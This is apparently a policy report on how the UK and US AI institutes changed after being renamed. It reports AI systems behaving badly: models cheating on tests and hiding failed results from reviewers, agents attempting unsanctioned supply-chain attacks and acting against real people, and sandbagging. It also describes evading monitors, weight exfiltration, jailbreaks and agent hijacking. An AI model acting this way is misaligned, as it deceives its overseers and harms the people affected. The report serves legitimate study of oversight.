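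Part of the plan repeats the June list with more detail. The centre was to lead tests of frontier models for national-security risks, in partnership with their developers and with agencies with expertise in cyber attacks and in chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. It was also to evaluate Chinese models for censorship and for agreement with the Communist Party's positions, which added testing for a kind of political bias to its remit, but only for those models. The instruction to remove misinformation and diversity from the federal AI risk framework went to NIST as a whole.

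Two other items bear on loss of control. The first is a research programme led by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, with the centre and the National Science Foundation as partners. It covers interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control systems for AI, and resistance to attack. This is the clearest official support for including loss of control in the centre's remit, but it is limited. DARPA leads the work, and the plan justifies it by the difficulty of using unpredictable systems in defence and other settings where lives are at stake, not as a precaution against AI that escapes human oversight.

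The second item is incident response. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of NIST slides, quotes the plan's aim that "if systems fail", the effects on critical services should be as small as possible. NIST, including the centre, was to work with the AI and cybersecurity industries to add AI to existing standards and response frameworks. This task goes beyond the three examples of June, because systems can also fail without an attacker, as in an ordinary breakdown in a power grid or hospital.

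In autumn 2026, according to NIST, the centre issued key practices for responding to incidents in "Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation". Training and most evaluation take place before a model is released to the public, so the practices mainly concern incidents before release. Such an incident could be a theft by outsiders or a model getting out of its test environment. Only the second would be a step towards loss of control.

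Neither Lutnick's list nor the centre's current list of tasks mentions loss of control. A director could cite the DARPA programme and the work on incidents to justify studying whether American models resist human correction, or cite the word "demonstrable" to justify not studying it. The remit permits this work without assigning it, so evidence of what happened to the work has to come from the centre's output.

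The government also gave a related job to other agencies. In June 2026 Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order that includes a voluntary framework for developers of frontier models. heise's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA and the Treasury are to develop a secret benchmark for deciding which models count as frontier models, and that the NSA will run it. The centre kept the unclassified tests that Lutnick had asked it to lead, but the limit to unclassified work now matters in practice, because an intelligence agency will decide which models count as frontier models.

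### The third name

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed Order 14434, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). It directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in letters, websites, reports and policy papers. Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026), an entry on a site that tracks whether official announcements come true, notes that the order sets no date for the switch and requires no changes to documents already issued.

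By the next afternoon, NIST had retitled its main page on AI, online since 2017, *Super intelligence*. On 6 December, Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies still used "AI". FedScoop called the centre "recently renamed" on 28 October, so it had changed its name within about four weeks of the order.

The order is about vocabulary across the executive branch. *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) describes the armed forces making the same change. Unlike Lutnick's statement, the order was not a verdict on the centre. It also does not fully explain the new name, because simply swapping the words would have produced a "Center for SI Standards and Innovation". Officials at NIST or the Commerce Department presumably chose the longer version while carrying out the order.

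The centre's duties did not change with its name. Its web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists the same general role and the same six groups of tasks as Lutnick's release, in the same order. "SI" replaces "AI" throughout, and the page keeps "demonstrable risks" and its three examples. The only other difference in the tasks is that the release named NIST's Information Technology Laboratory as a partner on standards, while the page lists "NIST staff". That edit may be older than the new name, and it changes only who helps the centre.

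The new term could mislead readers who know it from the debate about AI risk, where superintelligence means a machine that outthinks the best human minds in nearly every field. Many researchers fear that people could not control such a machine. Jason Blazakis argues in Talking Points Memo's *Trump’s Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026) that the change is more than a new name, because it takes Trump into the dispute over whether such machines would bring utopia or catastrophe. That may be true of public debate, but the new term did not change the centre's remit.

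The new name gives the centre no special responsibility for machines that surpass people. *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley, explains that "super intelligence" (SI) in the order covers what federal law already defines as AI. That definition covers machine-based systems that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives set by humans, so it would include an email spam filter. The "commercial SI systems" on the centre's page are therefore the "commercial AI systems" of June 2025.

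A law could change that. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the order gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a legal definition. The deadline fell on 28 November. Wiley expects the proposals to affect several statutes, including those that authorise NIST's work on AI standards, but Congress would have to pass any amendment. Trump has hinted at some concern about the technology. Giella reports that he said on 4 December that it "might be too super" and that "we have to be a little bit careful with that", but he did not assign any task when he said it.

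### The American list beside the British one

Peter Kyle and Lutnick both replaced "safety" with "security", but Kyle broadened the word to cover loss of control, while Lutnick used it in a sense closer to its usual meaning of protection against hostile people and states. A British researcher who wants to work on loss of control can quote a minister in support, but an American one has to argue from general phrases and from a partnership that another agency leads.

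Kyle explicitly excluded bias and pointed to other programmes for that work. Lutnick did not mention bias in the American task list, so he neither forbade the work nor said who else should do it. He also left out fraud and child sexual abuse, which Kyle had made a priority.

The two governments differed most in what they added to their institutes' work. Both told their scientists to examine foreign models, and Kyle promised to share the results with allies. Lutnick also asked the centre to assess the state of international competition, promote American dominance of technical standards and resist unnecessary foreign rules. His text makes no exception for allies, so the centre could one day oppose a British law on AI. In September 2026, according to Wiley, Kratsios argued at the United Nations Security Council against new international bodies that could constrain innovation. Britain, by contrast,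 wants its institute to help build a shared understanding of standards.

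## Whether British work on catastrophic risks continued

The record since February 2025 contains very little evidence that the renaming displaced the UK institute's work on catastrophic risks. Such evidence might include a risk dropped from the next research plan, a team that stopped publishing, or money moved from weapons and loss of control to fraud and abuse images. Under its new name, the institute published more on cyber attacks, loss of control and alignment than it had under the old one. Chemistry and biology are the doubtful case, because the institute published no separate post on them for nearly two years.

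### The research agenda and the Trends Report

On 11 March 2025, less than four weeks after the renaming, the AI Security Institute described its work on technical remedies in *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations*. Staff wrote that this gap was "growing fast". They were worried about large-scale misuse and about developers losing control of highly intelligent systems.

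The AI Security Institute published its full research agenda on 6 May. The agenda had eleven strands: the institute's six risk areas, two on the science of testing, and three on remedies (safeguards, control and alignment). Three of the strands (autonomous systems, control and alignment) dealt mainly with loss of control, and one with crime. The institute's criteria for choosing subjects were much like those of October 2024.

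The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, is better evidence than an agenda because it is based on finished work, whereas an institute can list a subject on its agenda without assigning anyone to it. The report draws on two years of evaluations, from both before and after the renaming. Its contributors include Jade Leung, Geoffrey Irving, Cozmin Ududec and Christopher Summerfield, all of whom had worked at the institute under its old name.

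### Chemical and biological misuse

In 2024 the institute tested models with more than 600 private questions on chemistry and biology. The 2025 agenda includes the subject as "dual-use science", science with both beneficial and dangerous uses, but gives no details of the work. After a late-2024 post on evaluating AI as a scientific assistant, the AI Security Institute listed nothing mainly about chemistry or biology until two studies appeared on 26 October 2026.

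One study tested whether developers can make open protein models safer by removing dangerous material from the training data. The researchers found that this filtering was effective and selective, but that its effects might not last through fine-tuning, in which a user trains the model further on extra data. In the other study, researchers asked leading coding agents to rebuild published biological AI tools from limited information. Developers can limit a risky tool to approved users, an approach called managed access, but this protects much less if an agent can recreate the tool from a scientific paper.

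Outsiders cannot tell from the long silence whether the team had shrunk or had kept its results secret. Secrecy seems more likely. The institute had already withheld its biology results from the joint Claude test in 2024, under its old name. Its 2025 agenda still listed dual-use science among the fields where its testing had most impact, and its safeguards researchers were working with the dual-use science team. The verdict is *kept*, with less confidence than for any other line of work, because nobody outside the institute can compare the scale of the work before and after the renaming.

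### Cyber attacks

By May 2025 the institute had more than 80 automated cyber tests, covering finding software flaws, gathering intelligence on a target and developing malicious tools. The hardest needed roughly the skill of a human expert. Automated tests are quick enough to run before a model's release, but they often underestimate what a model can do, because a skilled attacker would coax and correct it. The institute therefore added "expert probing", in which teams of cyber and AI specialists work directly with a model to find the least human help it needs to finish a task.

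The agenda also promised cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that testers can safely attack. Hacking puzzles of the kind used in 2024 usually test one skill each, whereas an agent on a range has to carry out a long series of steps, each dependent on the last. In early 2026 the AI Security Institute reported tests of seven language models on two ranges it had built.

In April the institute tested Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, and found continued improvement on puzzles and a significant improvement on the multi-step simulations. According to techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026), the institute found the model substantially more capable in cyber offence than any it had tested before. On 15 April the ministers Kendall and Jarvis (2026), in *AI cyber threats*, warned business leaders that new models were becoming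 capable of work that once took rare expertise, such as finding weaknesses in software. Within weeks of the Mythos test, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of the simulated attacks from start to finish.

The institute also tracks how long a task a model can manage. It estimates that the length of cyber task that models can reliably complete has doubled about every five months since late 2024. Length in such studies normally means the time that a skilled person would need, not the time that the model takes. The usual method has four steps:

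1. Testers time skilled people on a set of tasks, or ask experts to estimate the times.
2. They run a model on each task, preferably several times, and record how often it succeeds.
3. They fit a curve to the results, since success usually falls as tasks get longer, and read off the length at which the model still succeeds at a chosen rate.
4. They repeat this for successive models and work out how quickly the length is growing.

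A model that succeeds half the time on two-hour tasks may manage only much shorter ones if testers require an 80% success rate. Doubling every five months multiplies the task length by about 5.3 in a year, which would take models from ten-minute tasks to tasks of almost an hour. In May 2026 the institute reported that the doubling had sped up over time and that recent models had exceeded its earlier trends.

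The institute's research gives three reasons to treat this figure with caution. The institute calls the set of tasks "narrow", so the trend may not hold for every kind of attack. Computing budgets also affect the result. With the security firm Irregular, the institute found that agents succeed more often when testers let them process more text, and it later showed that raising the limit changes how fast the most advanced models appear to improve. In July 2026 it reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability tests, which can inflate a score unless the testers notice. A low computing limit has the opposite effect, making models look weaker than they are.

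Peter Kyle had also instructed the institute to test models from every country, and it came to use that instruction mainly for cyber testing. In July 2026 it found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. With a doubling time of five months, the open models were about one doubling behind. That leaves defenders little time, because a developer cannot withdraw an open model once people have downloaded it. The institute and the US centre also tested Kimi K3 together and found that it trailed the leading closed American models on cyber.

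Cyber work was *kept*, and the published part of it grew a great deal.

### Safeguards

Ten days before the renaming, the institute published principles for testing whether a model's safeguards prevent misuse. In May 2025, under its new name, it followed them with a worked example of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. These two publications show no sign of a change in direction.

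Part of the institute's research involves attacking AI safeguards. Its researchers tested early versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, a system for blocking dangerous requests and answers, and at a conference in 2025 they presented AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks for AI agents. Leading models often carried out the tasks without any jailbreak. Simple, reusable jailbreak prompts also worked on agents, which remained competent enough to complete malicious multi-step tasks. This last result is the worrying one, because a jailbreak that left a model confused would be of little use to a criminal. The institute now uses AgentHarm, including some tasks that it keeps private, to test models before release.

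In October 2025 the institute reported, with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, that data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in a model's training data, may be easier than researchers had believed. In February 2026 the institute described an automated attack called Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A universal jailbreak works on many different requests, so an attacker has to find it only once.

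The institute kept working on safeguards. It published fewer separate posts on them in 2026 than in 2025, but in May 2026 it agreed to work with Microsoft on safeguard testing, and the October study of protein models also tested a safeguard.

### Autonomous behaviour and loss of control

Before the renaming, the institute's published tests of autonomy mostly measured general skills, such as writing software. The AI Security Institute's 2025 agenda describes a more systematic approach, in which researchers start from possible accidents and work backwards to find which failures would have to combine to cause them, as engineers do in aviation and nuclear power. They break each dangerous ability into smaller ones, diagram how these build on each other, and write a test for each, often with simulated websites and networks.

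By May 2025 the UK institute had 50 tasks to test whether a model could copy itself across the internet, and that spring it released a benchmark on the subject, RepliBench. In one of the tasks, a model must smuggle out another model's weights, the numbers that make it work, while completing a legitimate job. The model passes only if another language model monitoring it fails to notice.

A model might also hide what it can do. Researchers call this sandbagging, and the agenda describes three forms of it. A model could perform badly when it recognises a test. It could behave well until it sees evidence of a date after pre-release testing. Or it could misbehave so rarely that testers miss it. If a model does something harmful once in 10,000 runs, a test of 1,000 runs has only about a 10% chance of catching it. In December 2025 the institute published a trial of ten methods for detecting sandbagging.

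The institute also studies what models are inclined to do, a subject missing from the US centre's task list. In November 2025 it reported alignment tests of three Claude models, including a pre-release version of Opus 4.5. In April 2026 it described tests of whether models would sabotage AI safety research. In September it reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people then install) more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

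In 2026, during a routine cyber test, the institute discovered that AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. It disclosed the incident, changed the security of its test systems, and in October published an analysis of why one model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had attempted a supply-chain attack. The incident is embarrassing for a safety tester, but it is also hard to reconcile with the idea that the institute had stopped looking at loss of control.

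A separate control team studies how to limit the damage from a model that works against its operators. The team gives an agent a legitimate main task and a forbidden side task, then checks whether monitoring catches the side task. It planned to concentrate on four side tasks: stealing model weights, stealing secrets, running unauthorised copies of a model inside a company, and sabotaging safety research. It released its test environments for outside researchers as ControlArena. By July 2026 the institute was also attacking leading AI companies' internal monitors to find weaknesses.

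This line was *kept* and expanded.

### Alignment research and its funding

Alignment research tries to prevent a model from being hostile, whereas control research assumes that it may be. The institute made a start on alignment in August 2024, when it announced a series of safety cases on loss of control and autonomy for models more advanced than any that then existed. By May 2025 it had an alignment team with its own plan. In a post on the forum LessWrong, the team said that it works on the problem of AI systems pursuing a harmful course of action outside human control, and that no known technical remedy is reliable beyond artificial general intelligence, roughly the point at which AI matches people across most intellectual work.

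The team began with honesty, since people could use an honest system to help with the rest of the research. It prefers to use what it calls an asymptotic guarantee, a proof that the system will have a certain property if training has converged, meaning it has settled on a stable result. Researchers also have to show that training does converge, for example by checking that the model tried enough different behaviours during training.

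One approach is debate, in which two AI systems argue about a question that is too hard for the human judge to answer alone. It works only if the honest side is easier to argue. A known obstacle is that a dishonest debater can build an "obfuscated" argument in polynomial time that an honest one would need exponential time to refute. For a problem of size 50, n² steps would be 2,500, while 2ⁿ steps would be about a million billion. The team was optimistic about finding solutions, but said these might depend on strict assumptions that it would then have to relax.

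The institute also funds research elsewhere. Its Challenge Fund offers grants of up to £200,000. The larger scheme is the Alignment Project, which the institute runs with a coalition of partners. In February 2026 it announced a first group of 60 projects and total funding of £27 million. That is about three times the maximum of £8.5 million for the institute's earlier systemic safety scheme, but some of the £27 million comes from partners, so it isn't a measure of the institute's own budget.

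The institute kept its alignment research, which grew from a small base. This suggests that "security" meant more than protection against criminals and hostile states, since a programme on the honesty of superintelligent machines would otherwise have been an obvious cut.

### Counting the publications

The AI Security Institute's list of posts allows a rough check on these verdicts. It contains 97 posts from February 2024 to 26 October 2026. The table assigns each post one main subject, based on its title and summary. Twenty-seven posts have no date, but the list is in date order, so their position shows the year.

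| Main subject | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to 26 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological misuse | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Cyber | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Safeguards | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| Loss of control, including alignment | 2 | 7 | 11 |
| Crime | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Effects on people and society, including persuasion | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Testing methods, or several risks at once | 10 | 11 | 9 |
| Partnerships and other news | 7 | 3 | 4 |
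| **Total** | **23** | **33** | **41** |

Only two of the 2025 posts came before the renaming, one on safeguards and one on safety cases in general.

Among posts about a single kind of risk, 4 of 6 were mainly about a catastrophic risk in 2024, 13 of 19 in 2025 and 23 of 28 in 2026. Part of the rise in number reflects the growth of the whole institute, so the shares are a fairer measure than the totals. Three posts in all were about crime, the subject that Kyle added. The list contains no sign that the criminal misuse team took people away from other work.

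Some of the table's classifications are debatable, because a paper can fit two subjects. The table lists the report on cheating in cyber tests and two studies of what agents do inside sealed test environments under loss of control. Moving all three elsewhere would leave loss of control with eight posts in 2026, still four times the figure for 2024. The table also counts every post equally, whether it is a joint statement with Germany or the result of months of experiments.

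A bigger problem is that the count misses secret work. The table has no cyber posts for 2025, although the institute had more than 80 cyber tests in May of that year. The count alone would suggest that the renamed institute had given up cyber security. The zero for chemistry and biology may be misleading for the same reason. The jump in cyber posts in 2026 may be too, since the institute may have decided to publish more of what it was already doing.

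Safeguards posts fell from six to one, which is the closest the list comes to showing that one subject displaced another. The institute labels most of these posts "Red Team". In 2025, six of the seven posts with that label were about safeguards against misuse and one was about misaligned models. In 2026, one of six was about safeguards, and the other five were about how models themselves behave or how well companies monitor them. If something crowded out safeguards, it was work on loss of control, the opposite of what critics expected from the word "security". Staff numbers for each team would be much better evidence than post counts.

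### The letter of 29 November 2026

In November 2026 the institute's directors wrote about loss of control to Andy Burnham, who had become prime minister in July. The institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, had said in May in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that the speed of AI compared with that of governments "keeps me up at night". The directors made a similar case in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (De Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), dated Sunday 29 November. Burnham's office released the four-page text (AI Security Institute, 2026) on 30 November, after he had read parts of it to the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs that questions the prime minister.

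In *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, Byrne (2026), one of the MPs present, published a transcript that includes the two passages Burnham read aloud. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes further passages, and its wording of the conclusion matches the transcript. The directors' argument is as follows.

AI companies now use AI to build their next models, and there is evidence that this is speeding up development. Faisal cites two company figures. OpenAI estimated that its research agents' work in September was worth about twice its researchers' pay, excluding shares, and Anthropic reported that AI led 26% of its research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. The directors wrote that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. They saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques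 would be adequate for much more capable systems. AI systems could therefore take over the work of building AI and speed it up while people become less able to monitor them.

The directors concluded from this that, if nothing changes, AI may advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, and that serious harm could follow. They prefaced this with "We believe, though remain highly uncertain". They said it was also highly uncertain how far the automation of AI research would go, including whether AI could ever build more capable AI without human involvement, which researchers call recursive self-improvement.

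Retellings can easily lose that double uncertainty. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), a Reuters story, attributes to the letter the statement that recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". In Byrne's transcript, Burnham says those words himself after he finishes quoting the letter. The "dangerous tipping point" in the government's press release is also Burnham's phrase.

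The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, an explainer published on the day of the release, is similarly balanced. It says that AI agents write code, run experiments and sometimes propose their own ideas, but that people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. It also says that progress could slow down as well as speed up. Whatever the speed, the primer gives a further reason for concern, which is that each generation of models shapes the next more as AI does more of the work.

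The institute also had its own evidence. Faisal reports that when the institute evaluated OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the model hid failed results from reviewers and, in 85% of runs, suspected it was being tested. The second finding makes reassuring test results less reliable, since a model may behave better when it suspects a test. In December the institute reported that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

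The institute had given much of this warning before. In March 2025 it wrote that remedies were falling behind capabilities, and in May its alignment team wrote that no known remedy was reliable for the most advanced systems. The directors added the claim that automated research might widen the gap, and they addressed it to the head of the government.

### The government's response

Burnham accepted the warning and made it the basis of British policy for 2027, when Britain holds the presidency of the G20 group of large economies. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four "guardrails" for an international agreement, which he wants to call the Manchester Compact:

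- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in;
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. The institute is to publish proposals for international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami in mid-December, and Burnham offered its expertise to other countries. The government said the Budget had provided another £500 million for testing frontier AI, for AI-powered cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, but did not say how much each would get.

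None of this requires developers to do anything about loss of control. Burnham asked the companies to be transparent and offered them independent evaluation. The only legislation in the announcement is a cyber security bill, which covers essential services, data centres and IT providers. He told the committee that independent experts might work inside the AI companies, but that too would need the companies' agreement or a new law.

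Byrne raised this weakness at the hearing. He said Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence in an outside evaluator's report, and asked whether the companies would really accept such principles. Burnham replied that he had been talking to the leading companies, including Anthropic, and that some people in the industry now wanted governments to intervene.

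## Whether American work on catastrophic risks continued

The US centre continued to test AI models after its renaming but made only a narrow part of that work public. The evaluations it published between June 2025 and July 2026 all concern Chinese models, which they compare with American ones. They all report findings on cyber skills, but none reports findings on biological or chemical weapons. The centre has published no evaluations since. Information about its work since then comes only from guidance documents, one chemistry test and a few anonymous sources.

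### A taskforce older than the new name

Howard Lutnick did not bring national-security testing to the centre. On 20 November 2024, under Biden, the centre launched the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) and took the chair. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, its partners came from four departments outside Commerce:

- Defense, including the NSA and the department's digital and AI office;
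- Energy, with ten of its national laboratories;
- Homeland Security, including CISA;
- Health and Human Services, through the National Institutes of Health.

The partners would design new tests, jointly assess national security risks and attack models to find their weak points. The work would cover radiological and nuclear security, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. Lutnick's three later examples of "demonstrable risks" were all on that list.

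In May 2026 NIST added a note to the old announcement, saying that the taskforce had kept expanding and now had participants from more than 10 agencies. It is hard to tell how much it had grown, because the founding list contains four departments, or about half a dozen bodies if offices such as the NSA are counted separately. NIST did not name the new participants or describe any test that the taskforce had run. The note is good evidence that the taskforce survived the change of government and the renaming, but it gives little indication of how much work the taskforce does.

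### Four reports on Chinese models

The centre's published evaluations became narrower over time. The table shows the subjects on which it reported findings. The last column covers a joint report with the UK institute.

| Subject | DeepSeek, Sept 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking, Dec 2025 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | Kimi K3, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber skills | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Software, science and mathematics | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
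| Hijacking of agents | Yes | No | No | No |
| Answering harmful requests | Yes | No | No | Cyber only |
| Political narratives | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Biological or chemical weapons | No | No | No | No |

The first report had the widest scope. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the centre compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). It used 19 benchmarks, some public and some it had built with universities and other agencies. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost all of them. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the American model solved over 20% more.

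Two of the security tests are directly relevant to misuse. One tested agent hijacking, in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email, hoping the agent will follow them instead of its user's instructions. Agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow the hidden instructions than agents running on the American frontier models. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. The other test used a common jailbreak with openly malicious requests. R1-0528 complied with 94% of them, compared with 8% for the American models.

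The centre also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives in their answers as the American models did.

In December 2025 CAISI, as the centre was then called, published a shorter report on Kimi K2 Thinking, which was the most capable Chinese model when Moonshot AI released it. The model scored 50.5% on CVE-Bench, a cyber benchmark, compared with 36.7% for DeepSeek V3.1 and 65.6% for GPT-5. But on Cybench, another cyber benchmark, it and DeepSeek V3.1 both scored 40%. Its answers in Chinese agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points, compared with 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic.

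The next report, on DeepSeek V4 Pro, dropped hijacking, jailbreaks and politics and concentrated on skill. CAISI (2026) ran nine benchmarks in five subjects and concluded that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier. To get a single figure from so many tests, the centre adapted item response theory, a method that examiners use to compare students who have answered different questions:

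1. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ, and each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ.
2. The chance that the model solves the task is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). A model therefore succeeds half the time on a task that exactly matches its ability.
3. The centre finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the recorded results, giving the five subjects equal weight.
4. It plots the abilities of the best American and Chinese models against time and compares the two trends.

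On the published scale, each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high. If V4 Pro would solve a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93% of the time.

The last of the four reports, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026), came out on 23 July, a week after Moonshot released the model and shortly before the company was due to publish the weights. Testers first gave Kimi K3 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and asked it to turn them into working attacks. The most serious result, arbitrary code execution, lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. Kimi K3 never achieved it, while the strongest models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

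UK AISI and CAISI then tested Kimi K3 on "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2, previously the leading open model in cyber. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once someone had given it initial access. The simulation is easier than a real attack because nobody defends the network and setting off an alarm has no consequences. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

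### How far to trust the comparisons

Readers could reasonably suspect bias in a report on Chinese AI from an agency with orders to promote American AI, and Lutnick gave them more reason to. In the announcement of the first report, he said that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous and shortsighted. The centre itself found only that the Chinese models' shortcomings may pose a risk.

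NIST's summary gives the twelvefold figure for hijacking without the underlying rates, which could be 60% and 5% or 6% and 0.5%. That difference would matter to a company choosing a model. The political test covers only one party's narratives, so it cannot show whether American models lean towards anyone else's. However, the White House had ordered that test in its AI Action Plan, and a broader one would have gone beyond the centre's instructions.

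Cost comparisons depend heavily on the choice of reference model. In September 2025 the centre reported that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best at a similar level of performance. It explained its choice more fully for V4 Pro, ruling out American models that performed much worse or cost much more. That left only GPT-5.4 mini, and V4 Pro was cheaper than that model on five of seven benchmarks.

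That result is one of the better reasons to trust the testers, since it did not suit the department's message. CAISI also chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, used two that were not fully public, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running the model properly. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro had scored about as well as models only two months old. Private tests help to explain the difference, because a developer cannot train a model on questions it has never seen, but they also prevent outsiders from checking CAISI's scoring.

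The single scale is the more serious problem for anyone interested in catastrophic risks, because averaging across subjects hides the differences between them. V4 Pro beat Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics benchmarks but scored only 32% on hacking puzzles, compared with 46% for Opus 4.6. The 32% is partly an estimate, because the centre ran only a sample of the puzzles and used its statistical model to fill in the rest. A lag of eight months in general skill need not mean the same lag in dangerous skills. In July 2026 the UK institute estimated the gap in cyber skills between leading open and closed models at four to seven months.

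None of the four reports is a safety evaluation of an American model. NIST's list of the centre's notices up to June 2026 contains no such evaluation after the joint test of OpenAI's o1 in December 2024. The list is incomplete, since it omits the Kimi K2 report, but it indicates that the centre stopped publishing safety evaluations of the models most Americans use before the renaming, about a year and a half before anyone reported an order to stop publishing.

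### Guidance on agents that exceed their instructions

The centre published less about particular models and more about how to test and manage them. ExecutiveGov reported that a draft on automated benchmarks was open for comment until the end of March 2026. According to NIST, two more documents followed, one on the statistics of evaluations and one on monitoring AI systems after release. The centre also agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys for the federal government, evaluate models before agencies use them.

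The centre's main new subject was AI agents, which it had already written about under its old name. In 2026 it began an initiative on standards for agents, which aimed to help people adopt them with confidence, make them work securely on their users' behalf and allow different systems to work together. These aims are mostly commercial, but a standard that stops an agent from obeying a hijacker's hidden instructions would also reduce the risk of cyber attacks.

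In October 2026 the centre went much further, publishing *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) with two security agencies. The document contains ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. The agencies want developers to limit what agents can do, watch for unexpected activity and secure the monitoring. After an incident, developers should keep the evidence, shut down the activity and check that containment works before restarting the agent. They should also tell affected parties, the government and the public.

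The definition of a "control incident" behind these practices matters most for judging the centre, because it describes an early form of loss of control without using that phrase. A control incident occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take, and in doing so compromises the limits its operator set on the task or the measures that ensure human oversight. An agent that breaks out of its test environment to finish a job would be one example. The definition excludes an outsider's theft of a model and an agent that obeys a hijacker, because an adversary is behind the action in both cases.

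Guidance on what to do after an agent disobeys goes beyond the three examples in Lutnick's list of tasks. But the US centre, unlike the UK institute, does not publish measurements of how often agents disobey or which models do.

Another part of NIST was working on similar subjects that autumn. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on a May meeting of more than 400 people, which covered harms from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions as well as attacks on AI systems. A week later NIST (2026) released a draft classification of attacks on agents and ways to limit them. NIST's cybersecurity programme issued both notices, so they are better evidence of the agency's interest than of the centre's output.

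NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), released in draft on 24 November, covers a method much needed in biological and chemical testing. Uplift is how much an AI system adds to what a person could already do. In the simplest test, researchers give one group of novices a model and another group only ordinary resources, then subtract the second group's success rate from the first's. If 30% succeed with the model and 20% without it, the uplift is 10 percentage points. A model's score on a chemistry exam doesn't measure uplift, because a person might have found the same answers with a short web search. The draft is open for comment until 22 February 2027.

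### DualChem

The clearest sign of recent work on chemistry is DualChem, which Scale AI released on 28 October 2026 under its February 2025 partnership with the centre. The government chose the subject, but Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that the idea for the partnership came from the company and dated from the centre's first months as the AI Safety Institute.

DualChem's 600 questions are deliberately ambiguous, whereas earlier tests mostly used obviously harmful requests. Scale's research lead, Madhu Sehwag, gave the example of asking how to synthesise a protein, when the same process could make something good or bad. Reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked the questions before Scale put them to about 30 frontier models.

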